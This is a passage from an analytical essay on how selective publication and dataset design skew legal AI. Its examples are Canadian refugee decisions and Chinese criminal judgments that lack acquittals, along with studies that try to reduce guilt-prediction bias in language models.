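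The official counterpart is the *recognition rate*, the share of grants among all grants and refusals, excluding abandoned or withdrawn claims. The Immigration and Refugee Board's *Claims (New System) by Country of Alleged Persecution* gives the totals for 2020, the last year of the published decisions. The Canadian Council for Refugees' *Refugee Protection Division, Statistics 2004* gives them for a year shortly before the published decisions begin.

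| | Grants | Refusals | Grant rate | Grants per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published decisions, 2006–2020 | 220 | 4,860 | 4.3% | 0.045 |
| All decisions, 2020 | 16,209 | 7,733 | 67.7% | 2.10 |
| All decisions, 2004 | 16,005 | 19,180 | 45.5% | 0.83 |

Dividing the true odds by the published odds, as in the formula for the hypothetical tribunal, shows how much more likely the Board was to publish a refusal than a grant. It was about 46 times as likely using the 2020 totals and about 18 times as likely using the 2004 totals.

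Neither figure is exact, because the recognition rate changed over the fifteen years that the published decisions span. Rehaag also records one outcome per decision, that of the main claimant, whereas the official totals may count relatives separately. But no plausible correction would remove the skew toward refusals. If the Board had granted only a third of claims throughout the period, refusals would still have been 11 times as likely as grants to be published. And if all 1,118 decisions missing from Rehaag's breakdown were grants, the published grant rate would be 22%, still less than half the official rate in either year.

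A skew of this size would make even claims that usually succeed appear to usually fail. In 2020 the Board granted 739 claims from Turkey and refused 32, a grant rate of 96%. For Mexico it granted 757 and refused 1,119, a grant rate of 40%. If it had published refusals from both countries at 46 times the rate of grants, the published grant rates would have been 33% for Turkey and 1% for Mexico. A model trained on those decisions would correctly rank Turkish claims above Mexican ones, but it would predict that a typical claimant from either country would lose.

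The published reasons probably also overrepresent the members (the Board's decision-makers) who refuse most often. *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (Rehaag, 2025) lists 25 members who each decided more than 30 cases in 2024 and granted every one. Another member granted 3.3%. The Board points out that members get different kinds of cases, and that some handle many easy files that need no hearing. That explains part of the spread, but one member granted 24.5% of claims when the expected rate, based on averages for the claimants' countries, was 82.8%. If members differed this much before 2020, a model trained on the published decisions would have learned mainly from the stricter members' reasoning.

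### Appeals look more accurate

The published appeal decisions have no comparable skew by outcome. Among those with clear timing and a clear result, claimants won 2,601 of 9,654, or 27%. In official data that Rehaag obtained, claimants won 30.6% of appeals decided on the merits in 2024. The Canadian Council for Refugees' *2018 refugee claim data* gives a figure of 28.4% for the late 2010s. The comparison is approximate because the published count also includes a few cases in which the government appealed and lost.

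The appeal record is still far from complete. Rehaag's collection has 14,156 appeal decisions from 2013 to 2025, while the Immigration and Refugee Board's *2020–21 Departmental Results Report* records almost 10,000 appeals finalized by the Appeal Division in that year alone. Even if the collected decisions have the same success rate as all appeals, they can contain a different mix of cases.

The 27% figure covers claimants who had nearly all lost once already, so a model can infer little from it about a new claimant's chances. Claimants won 35% of the published Federal Court cases in Rehaag's breakdown, but that figure, like the US Supreme Court's reversal rate, leaves out everyone whose case the court declined to hear.

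The Immigration and Refugee Board's *Decisions* page also lists "reasons of interest", appeal decisions that the Board offers its members as models of clear writing or of a useful approach to a difficult issue. Two additions from October 2026 concern sexual orientation. In one, the Appeal Division found that a Nigerian man was not credible about his orientation. The same part of the list marks eight older decisions as no longer of interest, including one that overturned a refusal and one that dismissed an appeal. Like other collections chosen to instruct, the list is a poor guide to how often members believe claimants.

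### Adding the missing grants

In July 2021 the Refugee Law Lab, a research group at York University in Toronto, launched the Refugee Law Lab Reporter to publish the grants that the Board did not. Its staff obtain redacted first-instance decisions through access-to-information requests. The lab argued at the launch that the shortage of published grants distorted the case law, made refugee decisions hard to study and left lawyers without successful examples to cite. By the time of Rehaag's study, the Reporter held 927 decisions from 2019 to 2024, all of them grants.

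The Reporter gives a model hundreds of examples of how members explain a grant, but adding it to the Board's published decisions does not make the combined set representative. Of the Reporter's decisions, 531 have clear timing and a clear result for the main claimant, and all but one of those claimants won. Adding these decisions to the Board's 5,080 raises the grant rate from 4% to 13%. To reach the 2020 recognition rate, the Board's set would need almost 10,000 more grants, over ten times what the Reporter contains.

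Even 10,000 grants would not help much if they came from different years than the Board's decisions. Those decisions end in 2020, and most of the Reporter's period falls after that. In the joined set, the first-instance grant rate is therefore about 4% before 2019 and about 100% from 2021 onwards. A model that used the dates could infer that Canada had begun to accept everyone. First-instance refusals after 2020 are now missing, although appeal decisions contain some information about many of them.

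The Reporter's grants are not a random sample of grants either, because its users can request a particular decision or type of decision. In Rehaag's breakdown, claims based on sexual orientation, gender identity or gender expression make up 32% of the Reporter's decisions and 6% of the Board's. Requests probably account for part of that difference, though some of it could come from changes in who sought protection after 2019. Whatever the cause, combining the two sets makes these claims look unusually strong.

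| Share of claims granted | Board's published decisions | Reporter | Joined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 18 of 285 (6%) | 170 of 170 (100%) | 188 of 455 (41%) |
| All other claims | 202 of 4,795 (4%) | 360 of 361 (almost 100%) | 562 of 5,156 (11%) |

Within each source, the two groups have similar grant rates. When the sources are combined, the first group appears to win almost four times as often, mainly because so many of its decisions come from the source that publishes only grants. The true gap could be larger or smaller, and it can't be determined from either source.

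A model could also learn to recognize the source instead of judging the claim. If it answered "granted" for every Reporter decision and "refused" for every decision the Board published, it would be right in 5,390 of 5,611 cases, or 96%, without considering the facts. A developer who tested it on held-back decisions from the same two sources would get the same high score, but the model would fail on a new claim, which belongs to neither source.

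Removing the source label would not hide the source, because dates and length also reveal it. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (Wallace and Rehaag, 2025) measures both collections in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The Board's decisions average about 11,800 tokens and the Reporter's about 2,700. Many of the Board's decisions probably appear in both English and French, but even at half their length they would be twice as long as the Reporter's. The Reporter therefore supplied 12% of the documents in the two collections at the time, but only 3% to 6% of the text. For a model that learns from every word, successful claims would make up an even smaller share of the training material than the number of decisions suggests.

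### What Rehaag could establish from a skewed record

Rehaag used these records to examine a new law. Since March 2026, people who claim protection more than a year after first entering Canada can no longer take their claims to the Refugee Protection Division. The rule covers claims made on or after June 3, 2025 by people who entered after June 24, 2020. Instead, an immigration officer assesses the danger they face, usually on paper. The government argued that genuine refugees claim promptly. Critics replied that people who fear persecution over their gender or sexual orientation often need longer to come forward.

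To test these claims, Rehaag used Qwen3.5, a language model that anyone can download, to extract the timing, grounds and outcome of each person's claim from 32,462 decisions from the Board, the Reporter and the Federal Court. Of these decisions, 28,852 were relevant. On a random sample, Qwen's answers matched those of Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, on 91% of the questions about timing and all but one of 555 outcomes. Rehaag then read 125 other decisions and found all but two of Qwen's answers defensible, though Rehaag was the only reviewer and knew the expected results.

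Some of the findings would hold no matter how selective the record was. The Board granted at least 98 late claims, 10 in its own published decisions and 88 in the Reporter. These grants prove that some people who claim late have good cases, but they don't show how often this happens.

Findings that depend on rates in the published record are weaker. Where the timing was clear, 11.7% of claims were late. Rehaag warns that such rates "say little about the refugee system as a whole", but later uses this one to assess the government's case. The true rate could be higher or lower. Delay can damage a claimant's credibility, so a record full of refusals may contain too many late claims. But members had no reason to mention an earlier visit to Canada that would now make a claim late, so the record may also miss some. The share is fairly stable across the sources, at 10.4% in the Board's first-instance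 decisions and in the Federal Court, 12.8% on appeal and 16.6% in the Reporter.

Rehaag relies mainly on comparisons within each source. Overall, 41.5% of late claims involved gender or sexual orientation, compared with 31.1% of timely ones. The same pattern appeared in all four sources, but the Reporter had only 88 late claims, and the difference there could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Comparing claims within one source removes differences between sources, but not the effect of selection inside it. As the example of the supporting document showed, a link between a fact and the outcome can survive when publication depends only on the outcome. Such selection can still distort a link between two facts, such as delay and type of claim. Suppose there are 1,000 gender-based claims and 1,000 others, and 100 in each group are late. The tribunal refuses 60% of late claims in both groups, but only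 20% of timely gender-based claims and 40% of timely others. If it publishes only refusals, 25% of the published gender-based claims are late (60 of 240), compared with 14% of the others (60 of 420). The published record shows a link between delay and type of claim that does not exist among all claims.

Rehaag concedes that this kind of selection could explain part of the association. The Reporter provides a partial check, because in the same example a record of grants alone would show the opposite pattern, with 5% of gender-based claims late compared with 7% of the others. In the real Reporter, late claims still disproportionately involve gender and sexual orientation. This suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation, but the check is weak because the numbers are small and users may have requested particular kinds of grant.

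The study also compares how late claims fared on review. Late claims involving gender or sexual orientation succeeded in 28% of appeals, compared with 19% for other late claims, and in 38% of Federal Court cases, compared with 27%. On appeal, though, timely claims involving gender or sexual orientation also did better than other timely claims (31% compared with 25%), so the advantage is not clearly tied to delay. In the Federal Court, the gap appeared only among late claims, because other late claims did worse than timely ones. Rehaag does not compare success rates at first instance, where the Board's published decisions contain only 10 late grants.

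Rehaag treats success on review as a measure of how often the system corrects its errors. But according to the Board's note, more than 43% of successful appeals involved evidence that arrived after the first decision. In those cases, the original member may have decided correctly on the evidence available at the time.

Rehaag acknowledges several other limits. The timing was unclear in 27% of the decisions, often because the Board had redacted dates. Most of the decisions concern people who came to Canada before the new rule could apply to them. The decisions are also not a reliable record of why someone claimed late. The comparisons do not control for country, year, legal representation or decision-maker.

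The government does not publish the officers' assessments that now replace hearings for late claimants, so outsiders can't check how those claims fare. Rehaag cites an acceptance rate of 33% for these assessments, compared with a five-year average of 63% at the Board, but the two groups of cases differ. Almost no future late claims will appear in the published record, except those where a refused claimant gets a hearing in the Federal Court.

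### How the decisions reach AI developers

Many Canadian decisions are free to read on CanLII, a website funded by the country's law societies, but its terms forbid bulk downloading. Access to Algorithmic Justice (A2AJ), a project led by Wallace and Rehaag, is an open alternative. It collects decisions from court websites, gets the Board's decisions through the same email list as legal publishers, and adds the Reporter's grants. It offered more than 116,000 decisions by September 2025 and now offers more than 180,000.

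Developers can download the whole collection from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Wallace and Rehaag list training language models among its intended uses. *CanLegalRAGBench*, a test for chatbots that answer questions about Canadian law, takes some of its cases from A2AJ.

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can also search the collection while answering a question, so the skew can affect a model that never trained on these decisions. If a user asks how the Board has treated similar claims, an assistant that searches the Board's first-instance decisions will find mostly refusals up to 2018 and only grants after 2020.

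A2AJ's *Canadian Legal Data* page labels the Board's first-instance decisions, its appeal decisions and the Reporter each as a "sample". Developers can learn from this label that the collections are incomplete, but not that one has 4% grants, another has only grants, and the appeals have a success rate that roughly matches the official one. A developer who took "sample" to mean "random sample" would make a serious mistake with all but the appeals.

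The documentation for A2AJ's predecessor, the Refugee Law Lab's *Canadian Legal Data*, says more explicitly that publicly available decisions are not representative and that generative models built partly on the dataset "risk amplifying negative refugee decision-making". The warning is reasonable given what the collection contains, but it is a prediction, not a test result.

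## Chinese criminal judgments: datasets that contain no acquittals

Nobody has tested the Refugee Law Lab's warning about refusals, but researchers have run a comparable test for Chinese criminal law. In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave language models the facts of criminal cases, half of which they had rewritten so that the accused should go free. The best specialist legal model cleared none of these defendants. Selective publication explains little of this result, even though Chinese courts withhold many judgments and have deleted many others.

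### How courts opened their records and partly closed them

In 2014 the Supreme People's Court began requiring Chinese courts to post most of their judgments on a national website, China Judgments Online. Revised rules took effect in October 2016 (translated by the human rights group Dui Hua, 2016). Courts must post a judgment within seven working days of its taking effect, unless it involves state secrets, juvenile crime, divorce, child custody or (usually) a mediated settlement. They can also withhold anything else they consider unsuitable if a vice-president of the court approves, but they must then publish the case number and the reason, unless this would reveal state secrets.

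Courts complied unevenly. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) found only one provincial high court, Jilin's, that consistently gave reasons for withholding judgments. An earlier study, *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues), examined about a million documents from Henan Province. According to a 2017 summary of the study, *中国法院判决的大规模数字化*, courts posted roughly half of their 2014 cases, and the share varied widely between courts.

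It is hard to count what is missing because China doesn't systematically publish caseloads for individual courts. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, describe a way around this that relies on case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order, so gaps in the published numbers reveal missing cases. If k judgments are online and the highest case number among them is m, the estimated total is

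$$\hat{N} = m\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) - 1$$

The China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, a web page for the same project, gives the example of a court that has published seven judgments, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. The formula gives a total of 11 × 8/7 − 1, or about 12 cases, so the court has published about 58% of them. When the team compared its estimates with 110 known totals, the median error for criminal cases was 4.1%.

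By this method, the estimated share of cases that courts published from 2013 to 2018 was about 68% for criminal cases, 57% for administrative cases and 40% for civil cases. The shares were often much lower in western regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. But a gap in the numbering doesn't show how the missing case ended, so these estimates can't show whether acquittals are missing more often than convictions.

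In 2021 whole categories of judgment began to disappear from the website. Liebman and colleagues could see what was missing because they had a copy of all 42 million cases that courts made public between January 2014 and September 2018. Between August 2020 and July 2021, the number of online criminal judgments dating from 2013 to 2018 fell by 633,153, or 9%, and judgments for some crimes disappeared almost completely.

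| Crime (trials decided in 2015 and 2016) | Judgments in the researchers' copy | Judgments online in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and causing trouble | 45,872 | 2 |
| Illegal business activities | 8,713 | 5 |
| Extortion | 7,904 | 1 |
| Using cults to undermine the law | 1,347 | 0 |
| Counterfeiting registered trademarks | 2,174 | 1,191 |

Prosecutors sometimes use the charge of "picking quarrels" against dissidents, but most of the deleted cases were routine. Liebman and colleagues infer that a few sensitive cases led officials to remove entire categories, but they could not find out who ordered the deletions. Dui Hua reports that all of the Supreme People's Court's reviews of death sentences have also disappeared.

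Courts also posted fewer new judgments. In October 2023 the website held 1.48 million criminal cases decided in 2019 but only 177,350 decided in 2022. Wu and Yang report that uploads have partly recovered since 2024, though they don't yet know whether the recovery extends to all regions and kinds of case. By July 2026 the site held more than 166 million judgments. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has told local courts to stop removing judges' names and case numbers. If courts obey, outsiders can keep using case numbers to estimate what is missing.

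### CAIL2018 and the label it lacks

*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) is the standard dataset for Chinese *legal judgment prediction*, the task of predicting a case's outcome from a description of its facts. It predates the mass deletions. The researchers started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online and kept only judgments with a single defendant. They took the description of the facts from each judgment and used pattern matching to extract the relevant articles of law, the charge and the prison term. They then dropped charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times, which left 2,676,075 cases and 202 charges.

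A classifier trained on CAIL2018 is given the facts of a case and selects from those 202 charges, with no option for "not guilty". Xiao and colleagues never mention acquittals.

Xiao and colleagues' other filters also removed information about how people avoid conviction. They excluded roughly the first hundred articles of China's Criminal Law because these don't define particular crimes, but those articles contain the rules on self-defence, mental illness and the age of criminal responsibility. By keeping only judgments, they probably also lost the orders that send mentally ill people for compulsory treatment instead of punishing them, because the 2016 rules require courts to publish these orders as "decisions" rather than judgments.

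CAIL2018 was the basis of a national competition, described in *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), and later datasets followed its design. One of them, CAIL-Long, has 1.13 million criminal cases, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022). Zhang and colleagues compared six earlier datasets, including CAIL2018 and CAIL-Long, and found that none had a "not guilty" label. Even research on fairness tends to assume a conviction. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) looked for bias in 16 language models. Its main measure was the length of the prison sentence each model chose.

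### Rewriting convictions as acquittals

Zhang and colleagues had no acquittals to work with, so they created some and called the result LJPIV (Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts). It follows a three-step test from German legal theory that they apply to Chinese law. A court asks whether the conduct fits the definition of the offence, whether it was unlawful (self-defence, for instance, makes it lawful), and whether the accused was culpable, meaning old enough and mentally able to answer for it. The accused is guilty only if all three answers are yes.

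Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conviction for illegally felling trees, an offence that requires a total of at least 10 cubic metres of timber. A language model first picked out the sentences that mattered to the verdict. The researchers then gave a model the legal definition of the crime and told it to change the defendant's conduct so that it no longer met the definition. The model reduced the volume of timber to 3 cubic metres, which was enough on its own to change the correct answer from the felling charge to "innocent".

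They altered other cases at the later steps. In one, the defendant still seriously injures someone, but the new facts make the act self-defence. For culpability, they changed the description of the accused, for example by making them too young to be criminally responsible. The model checked its own rewrites for contradictions, and five legal annotators then inspected random batches over five rounds and corrected the faults they found.

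The main test set has 560 cases covering 112 charges. Half are original convictions and half are rewritten cases. Of the 280 rewritten cases, about 168 fail at the offence step, 56 at unlawfulness and 56 at culpability.

Some of the "innocent" labels are doubtful. At the culpability step, Zhang and colleagues treat being deaf, mute or blind as a reason to acquit. Under Article 19 of the Criminal Law, a court may reduce or waive punishment for someone who is blind, or both deaf and mute, but the person is still guilty. If the rewriting model used its three culpability scenarios equally often, this problem affects about 19 of the 280 cases, too few to change the overall result.

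The rewritten cases are also clearer than many real ones. The facts state that the defendant felled 3 cubic metres, whereas in a real trial the two sides might dispute the amount. This clarity makes the models' failures more striking, but it also means a good score on LJPIV would not show that a model can weigh conflicting evidence.

### What an F1 below 0.3 means

The headline result is that no legal model reached an *F1* of 0.3. F1 combines two measures. For a given label, *precision* is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the cases deserving that label that get it. Then

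$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose ten defendants felled trees, five of them illegally, and a model labels all ten guilty of illegal felling. Its precision for that charge is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results. (The best legal model, DISC-LawLLM, had a precision of 0.305 and a recall of 0.351. Calculating F1 from those averages would give about 0.33, but its reported F1 is 0.295.) If so, "innocent" counts only as much as any single charge, though half the cases have that label. A model that always named the original charge correctly and never acquitted anyone could score about 0.66.

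An F1 below 0.3 reflects more than a failure to acquit, since DISC-LawLLM also got 39% of the guilty cases wrong. The other two legal models, LexiLaw and fuzi.mingcha, had F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.21. On two smaller test sets that Zhang and colleagues built from other collections, none of the three scored above 0.17.

DISC-LawLLM was right in 61% of the guilty cases and none of the not-guilty ones. Its *false guilty rate*, the share of not-guilty cases for which a model predicts guilt, was therefore 100%. In the published examples, it missed even the self-defence and the defendant's age.

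### Why the acquittals are missing

Chinese courts acquit very few people. Dui Hua's *China’s 2022 Acquittal Rate Lowest in Two Decades* (2023) gives official figures of 631 acquittals among 1,431,585 defendants in 2022, or 0.044%, down from 0.647% in 2003. According to Caixin's *Why China’s Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026), courts acquitted 3,221 people from 2021 to 2025, 41.2% fewer than in the previous five years. A model that always predicted guilt would be right more than 99.9% of the time about real defendants who get a verdict. It would get the stated norm wrong, because the law excuses self-defence, but its predictions would closely match the applied norm.

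Prosecutors also drop cases before trial. In 2025, they received cases against 1.75 million people for review (Shan, 2026) and charged 1.404 million people (Supreme People's Procuratorate, *最高人民检察院工作报告*, the prosecutors' annual work report, 2026). The difference is about 350,000, more than 500 times the average number of acquittals in a year. It can include unfinished cases and people whose offences prosecutors considered too minor to charge, so it is not a count of innocent people. But if prosecutors dropped only 1% of these cases because the evidence was too weak, that would still be about five times the number of acquittals.

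Prosecutors have reason to avoid acquittals even after they bring charges. Dui Hua explains that an acquittal can harm a prosecutor's performance assessment and that an unspoken rule lets prosecutors withdraw a weak case before the verdict. In 2026 the national prosecutors' office still listed low numbers of acquittals and withdrawn cases among its good results, according to the Heyuan People's Procuratorate's *最高检召开检委会(扩大)会议专题分析研判会商2026年第一季度检察机关办案质效* (2026).

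Private prosecutions, which victims bring themselves, avoid this screening. China Justice Observer's *Acquittal Rate Stands at 0.058% in China* divides 4,772 acquittals over five years by the 8.273 million people whom state prosecutors charged. But 2,097 of those acquittals came from private prosecutions, so the acquittal rate in state prosecutions was 0.032%.

Someone who has just been arrested is much more likely to avoid conviction than these acquittal rates imply. As with lawsuits that settle, publishing every judgment would not correct this impression.

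Courts may also be less likely to publish acquittals, but nobody seems to have measured this. Liebman and colleagues break down deletions by crime, not by verdict. They find that courts tended to remove cases that reflected badly on other legal institutions, and an acquittal can embarrass the police and prosecutors. But some acquittals do reach researchers. Bai's *司法潜见对定罪过程的影响* compared guilty and not-guilty verdicts in a sample of 320,000 criminal judgments.

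Even without a publication rate for acquittals, we can estimate how large the bias would have to be to keep them out of CAIL2018. In the years before its release, courts acquitted at least seven defendants in every 10,000. At that rate, 2.68 million cases would include almost 1,900 acquittals. If courts had published acquittals at a tenth of the rate of convictions, about 190 would still have appeared, well above the cutoff of 30 that Xiao and colleagues set for charges. Acquittals would have fallen below that cutoff only if they were about 60 times less likely than convictions to be published. The equivalent figure for Canadian refugee grants is smaller, at roughly 46.

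This estimate assumes that defendants tried alone are acquitted about as often as others. If that is roughly right, the dataset has no acquittals mainly because of its design. With 1,900 cases, "not guilty" would have been nearly six times as common as the average of the ten rarest charges that Xiao and colleagues kept. The 2021 deletions can't be responsible, since CAIL2018 came out three years earlier. Selective publication couldn't have much effect on the base rate either. If courts had withheld every acquittal, the published conviction rate would have risen only from about 99.93% to 100%.

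Adding the label might not have helped much by itself. The most accurate of the three programs that Xiao and colleagues tested on CAIL2018 named the right charge in 97.6% of cases, but its average recall across charges was only 21.4%. Its accuracy was high because the ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases, but it missed most cases involving rare charges. It might also have missed 1,900 acquittals.

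Selective publication matters more for some kinds of case than others. Courts are not allowed to post juvenile cases, so a model has few examples of how they treat young defendants. A developer who downloaded the website in 2018 would have found tens of thousands of "picking quarrels" judgments from 2015 and 2016, but almost none of them are there today.

### A missing answer or a mistaken belief

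A classifier that must choose one of 202 charges will assign a charge to an innocent person whatever it has learned about the law, because acquittal is not an option. This error does not show that the classifier has learned that self-defence is no excuse, or that courts ignore it.

As a language model, DISC-LawLLM could have written "innocent", but it never did. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its legal training included only guilty verdicts. That is plausible, but the model could have learned from such training either that people in these situations are guilty or just that the answer to this kind of question is always the name of a crime.

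Experiments by Zhang and colleagues with two general-purpose models, Qwen2 and Baichuan2, suggest that the wording of the question matters a great deal. The researchers first asked for a conviction directly, then told the models to consider innocence. Finally, they split the task into three questions, which asked what the charge was, whether the accused had acted in self-defence or out of necessity, and whether age, disability or mental illness removed responsibility. If the model answered yes to either of the last two, the researchers recorded a not-guilty verdict.

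| Accuracy on the 560 cases | Direct question | Told to consider innocence | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 29.8% | 35.2% | 50.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 24.5% | 27.7% | 46.3% |

The models did not change between these tests, so the gains came entirely from how Zhang and colleagues asked and combined the questions. At least some of the errors under the direct question were therefore not due to missing legal knowledge. Further training on LJPIV cases raised accuracy much more than changing the questions did.

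The gains are less impressive than they look, however. Half of the defendants are innocent, so a model that acquitted everyone would be right 50% of the time. Qwen2 did not acquit everyone, because its F1 also rose, from 0.27 to 0.33, and a model that always answered "innocent" would have an F1 close to zero. But Zhang and colleagues do not report Qwen2's *false not-guilty rate*, the share of cases that should end in "guilty" where the model predicts no guilt, so we can't tell how many guilty people it acquitted.

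Qwen2 may also have reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. It got 117 more cases right when asked three questions than when asked the direct question, but only about 112 of the 560 cases depend on self-defence, necessity or responsibility. Unless the first of the three questions also worked better than the direct question, the model must have acquitted some people, such as the tree-feller, based on an excuse that did not exist.

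Comparing the legal and general-purpose models doesn't settle what caused the bias either. Qwen2, which had not had the same specialist training as DISC-LawLLM, was slightly less accurate on the direct question (29.8% compared with 30.5%). The two models also differ in age and design, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how Qwen2's correct answers to that question were split between guilty and innocent defendants. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on convictions alone and another copy on the same number of cases, including some acquittals, then ask both the same questions.

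Zhang and colleagues did not put the three questions to DISC-LawLLM. If it recognized self-defence when asked about it directly, its 100% false guilty rate would be largely due to the answer format. If it still failed to recognize it, that would be better evidence that it had never learned the rule or had lost it in training. To test what the model has learned about the courts, a researcher would need to ask a different question, such as how many of every 10,000 defendants Chinese courts acquit. A model could answer "about five", which is close to correct, and still convict every defendant in LJPIV.

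## Three attempts to correct models that over-predict guilt

After finding that the best legal model cleared none of the innocent defendants, Zhang and colleagues tried training models on invented acquittals. In 2026 a second team prompted a model to argue for the defence before it reached a verdict, and a third edited models' weights. Each method reduced wrongful predictions of guilt on at least one test. But a model can do that just by predicting guilt less often for all defendants, so we also need to know how many guilty defendants it wrongly clears.

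### Two error rates

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested Qwen2.5, a small general-purpose model, on the 560 Chinese cases in the main LJPIV test set. They told it to pick out the key facts and then work through the three legal steps (offence, unlawfulness and culpability). Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Model predicts guilty | Model predicts not guilty | Error rate |
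|---|---|---|---|
| 280 cases that should end in "guilty" | 269 | 11 | False not-guilty rate: 3.93% |
| 280 cases that should end in "not guilty" | 149 | 131 | False guilty rate: 53.21% |

Jeong and Lee gave a defence lawyer to a model that had already trained on invented acquittals. The model acquitted all 280 innocent defendants, but also 277 of the 280 guilty ones. Its false guilty rate was zero and its false not-guilty rate was 98.9%, nearly the same as if it had acquitted everyone.

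A model may predict guilt too often because its threshold is too low, so it answers "guilty" on too little evidence. Or it may have the wrong boundary between guilty and not-guilty cases, so it gives felling 3 cubic metres of timber the same guilt score as felling 12. Raising the threshold lowers the false guilty rate but tends to raise the false not-guilty rate. No threshold can separate two cases with the same score, so the model needs a better boundary to tell them apart.

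### Training on invented acquittals

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the problem with *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They used convictions and the rewritten versions in which the accused should go free. They trained one variant to give only the verdict and another to go through the three legal steps first.

Jeong and Lee trained Qwen2.5 this way and compared it with the untrained model on three collections. Two contain LJPIV cases, one built from CAIL2018, as the training data was, and the other from ELAM, another Chinese collection. The third contains real Korean judgments.

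| Test cases | False guilty rate, before and after fine-tuning | False not-guilty rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LJPIV cases from CAIL2018 | 53.21% → 9.29% | 3.93% → 27.14% |
| LJPIV cases from ELAM | 56.40% → 47.60% | 5.60% → 2.40% |
| Real Korean judgments | 84.49% → 82.93% | 9.99% → 50.12% |

The fine-tuned model made 102 errors instead of 160 on cases like those it had trained on. It improved much less on the ELAM cases. On the Korean judgments, it did worse than chance, predicting guilt for 83% of the people courts had acquitted but only 50% of those they had convicted.

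Jeong and Lee attribute this to artificial clues in invented cases. In one LJPIV case, a man chokes his wife until she stops reacting, supposedly to stop her jumping off a building. He then locks the door in case someone else comes in and hurts her. The text states his good intentions at each point. In a real Korean acquittal, a passenger punches a driver, who grapples with him to restrain him. They fall, and the passenger later dies of a head injury. The text states the driver's purpose in grappling, but a reader has to infer his innocence from the order of events. A model that has learned to look for conspicuous excuses may miss such a case.

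That explanation is plausible, but the Korean result could have other causes. The fine-tuning used Chinese cases, so the Korean test changed the country and its law as well as the kind of innocence. It probably changed the language too, since the public version of the Korean data is in Korean. The ELAM result is better evidence because those cases are also Chinese, and the training still helped only a little.

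In a cleaner test, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, fine-tuned Qwen3, a newer model, on 9,181 Chinese convictions and a rewritten version of each in which the facts no longer supported the charge. The model was right about 99% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. They then replaced the facts in the convictions from those new pairs with a single sentence saying that the defendant was accused of the crime. The model found the charge established in all 1,150 of these texts, compared with 99% when it saw the full facts.

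Raising the threshold didn't fix this model either. When Wang and colleagues raised it until the model accepted only 12.5% of the bare accusations, the model accepted just 18.7% of the texts with full facts. It had apparently learned to detect invented excuses and to convict whenever it found none, so it convicted on bare accusations, which contain no excuses. The test is harsh because the training data included no texts this short, but a legal model should be able to distinguish an accusation from proof.

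### Adding a defence lawyer

Jeong and Lee's own method, OBJECTION, needs no training. At each legal step, the model first gives an opinion as the judge. The researchers then prompt the same model to act as a defence lawyer and build the strongest case it can from the stated facts. Finally, the model reads that argument and decides the step again as the judge. If it decides any step in the defendant's favour, the process stops with an acquittal.

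In one of Jeong and Lee's examples, a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, came back with a knife and stabbed at the defendant. After someone took the knife away, the defendant held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police arrived. The man died. The model's first opinion was that this was not lawful self-defence because the danger had ended when the man lost the knife. In the lawyer role, it pointed out that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, who had called the police twice. The model's revised opinion accepted self-defence.

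To test the method on real acquittals, Jeong and Lee built a dataset called Natural Innocent from 3,412 South Korean trial court judgments, made up of 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. They found the acquittals by searching for phrases such as "lack of proof" and "self-defense", and a police investigator checked which legal step each one was based on. The public version, described on the *Natural Innocent* dataset page, is a revised set of 3,200 cases from 2004 to 2025. It has 98 acquittals at the culpability step, down from 226 in the original, so repeating the test on it may give somewhat different figures.

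OBJECTION's headline false guilty rate on the Korean judgments was 16.69%, compared with 82.93% for the model fine-tuned on invented cases. The 16.69% figure comes from Qwen2.5, which did better than the four other models Jeong and Lee tried.

| Korean judgments | False guilty rate, without and with the lawyer | False not-guilty rate, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% |
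| Gemma 2 | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% → 58% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% → 62% | not reported |

The method made wrongful guilty verdicts more common with Llama 3.1, which had been acquitting nearly half of the guilty defendants. It made almost no difference with GPT-4.1 mini.

Even where the method reduced false guilty predictions, it increased false not-guilty ones. On the 560 LJPIV cases, Qwen2.5's false guilty rate fell from 53.21% to 10.71%, so it wrongly labelled 119 fewer innocent people guilty. Its false not-guilty rate rose from 3.93% to 33.93%, so it wrongly labelled 84 more guilty people not guilty.

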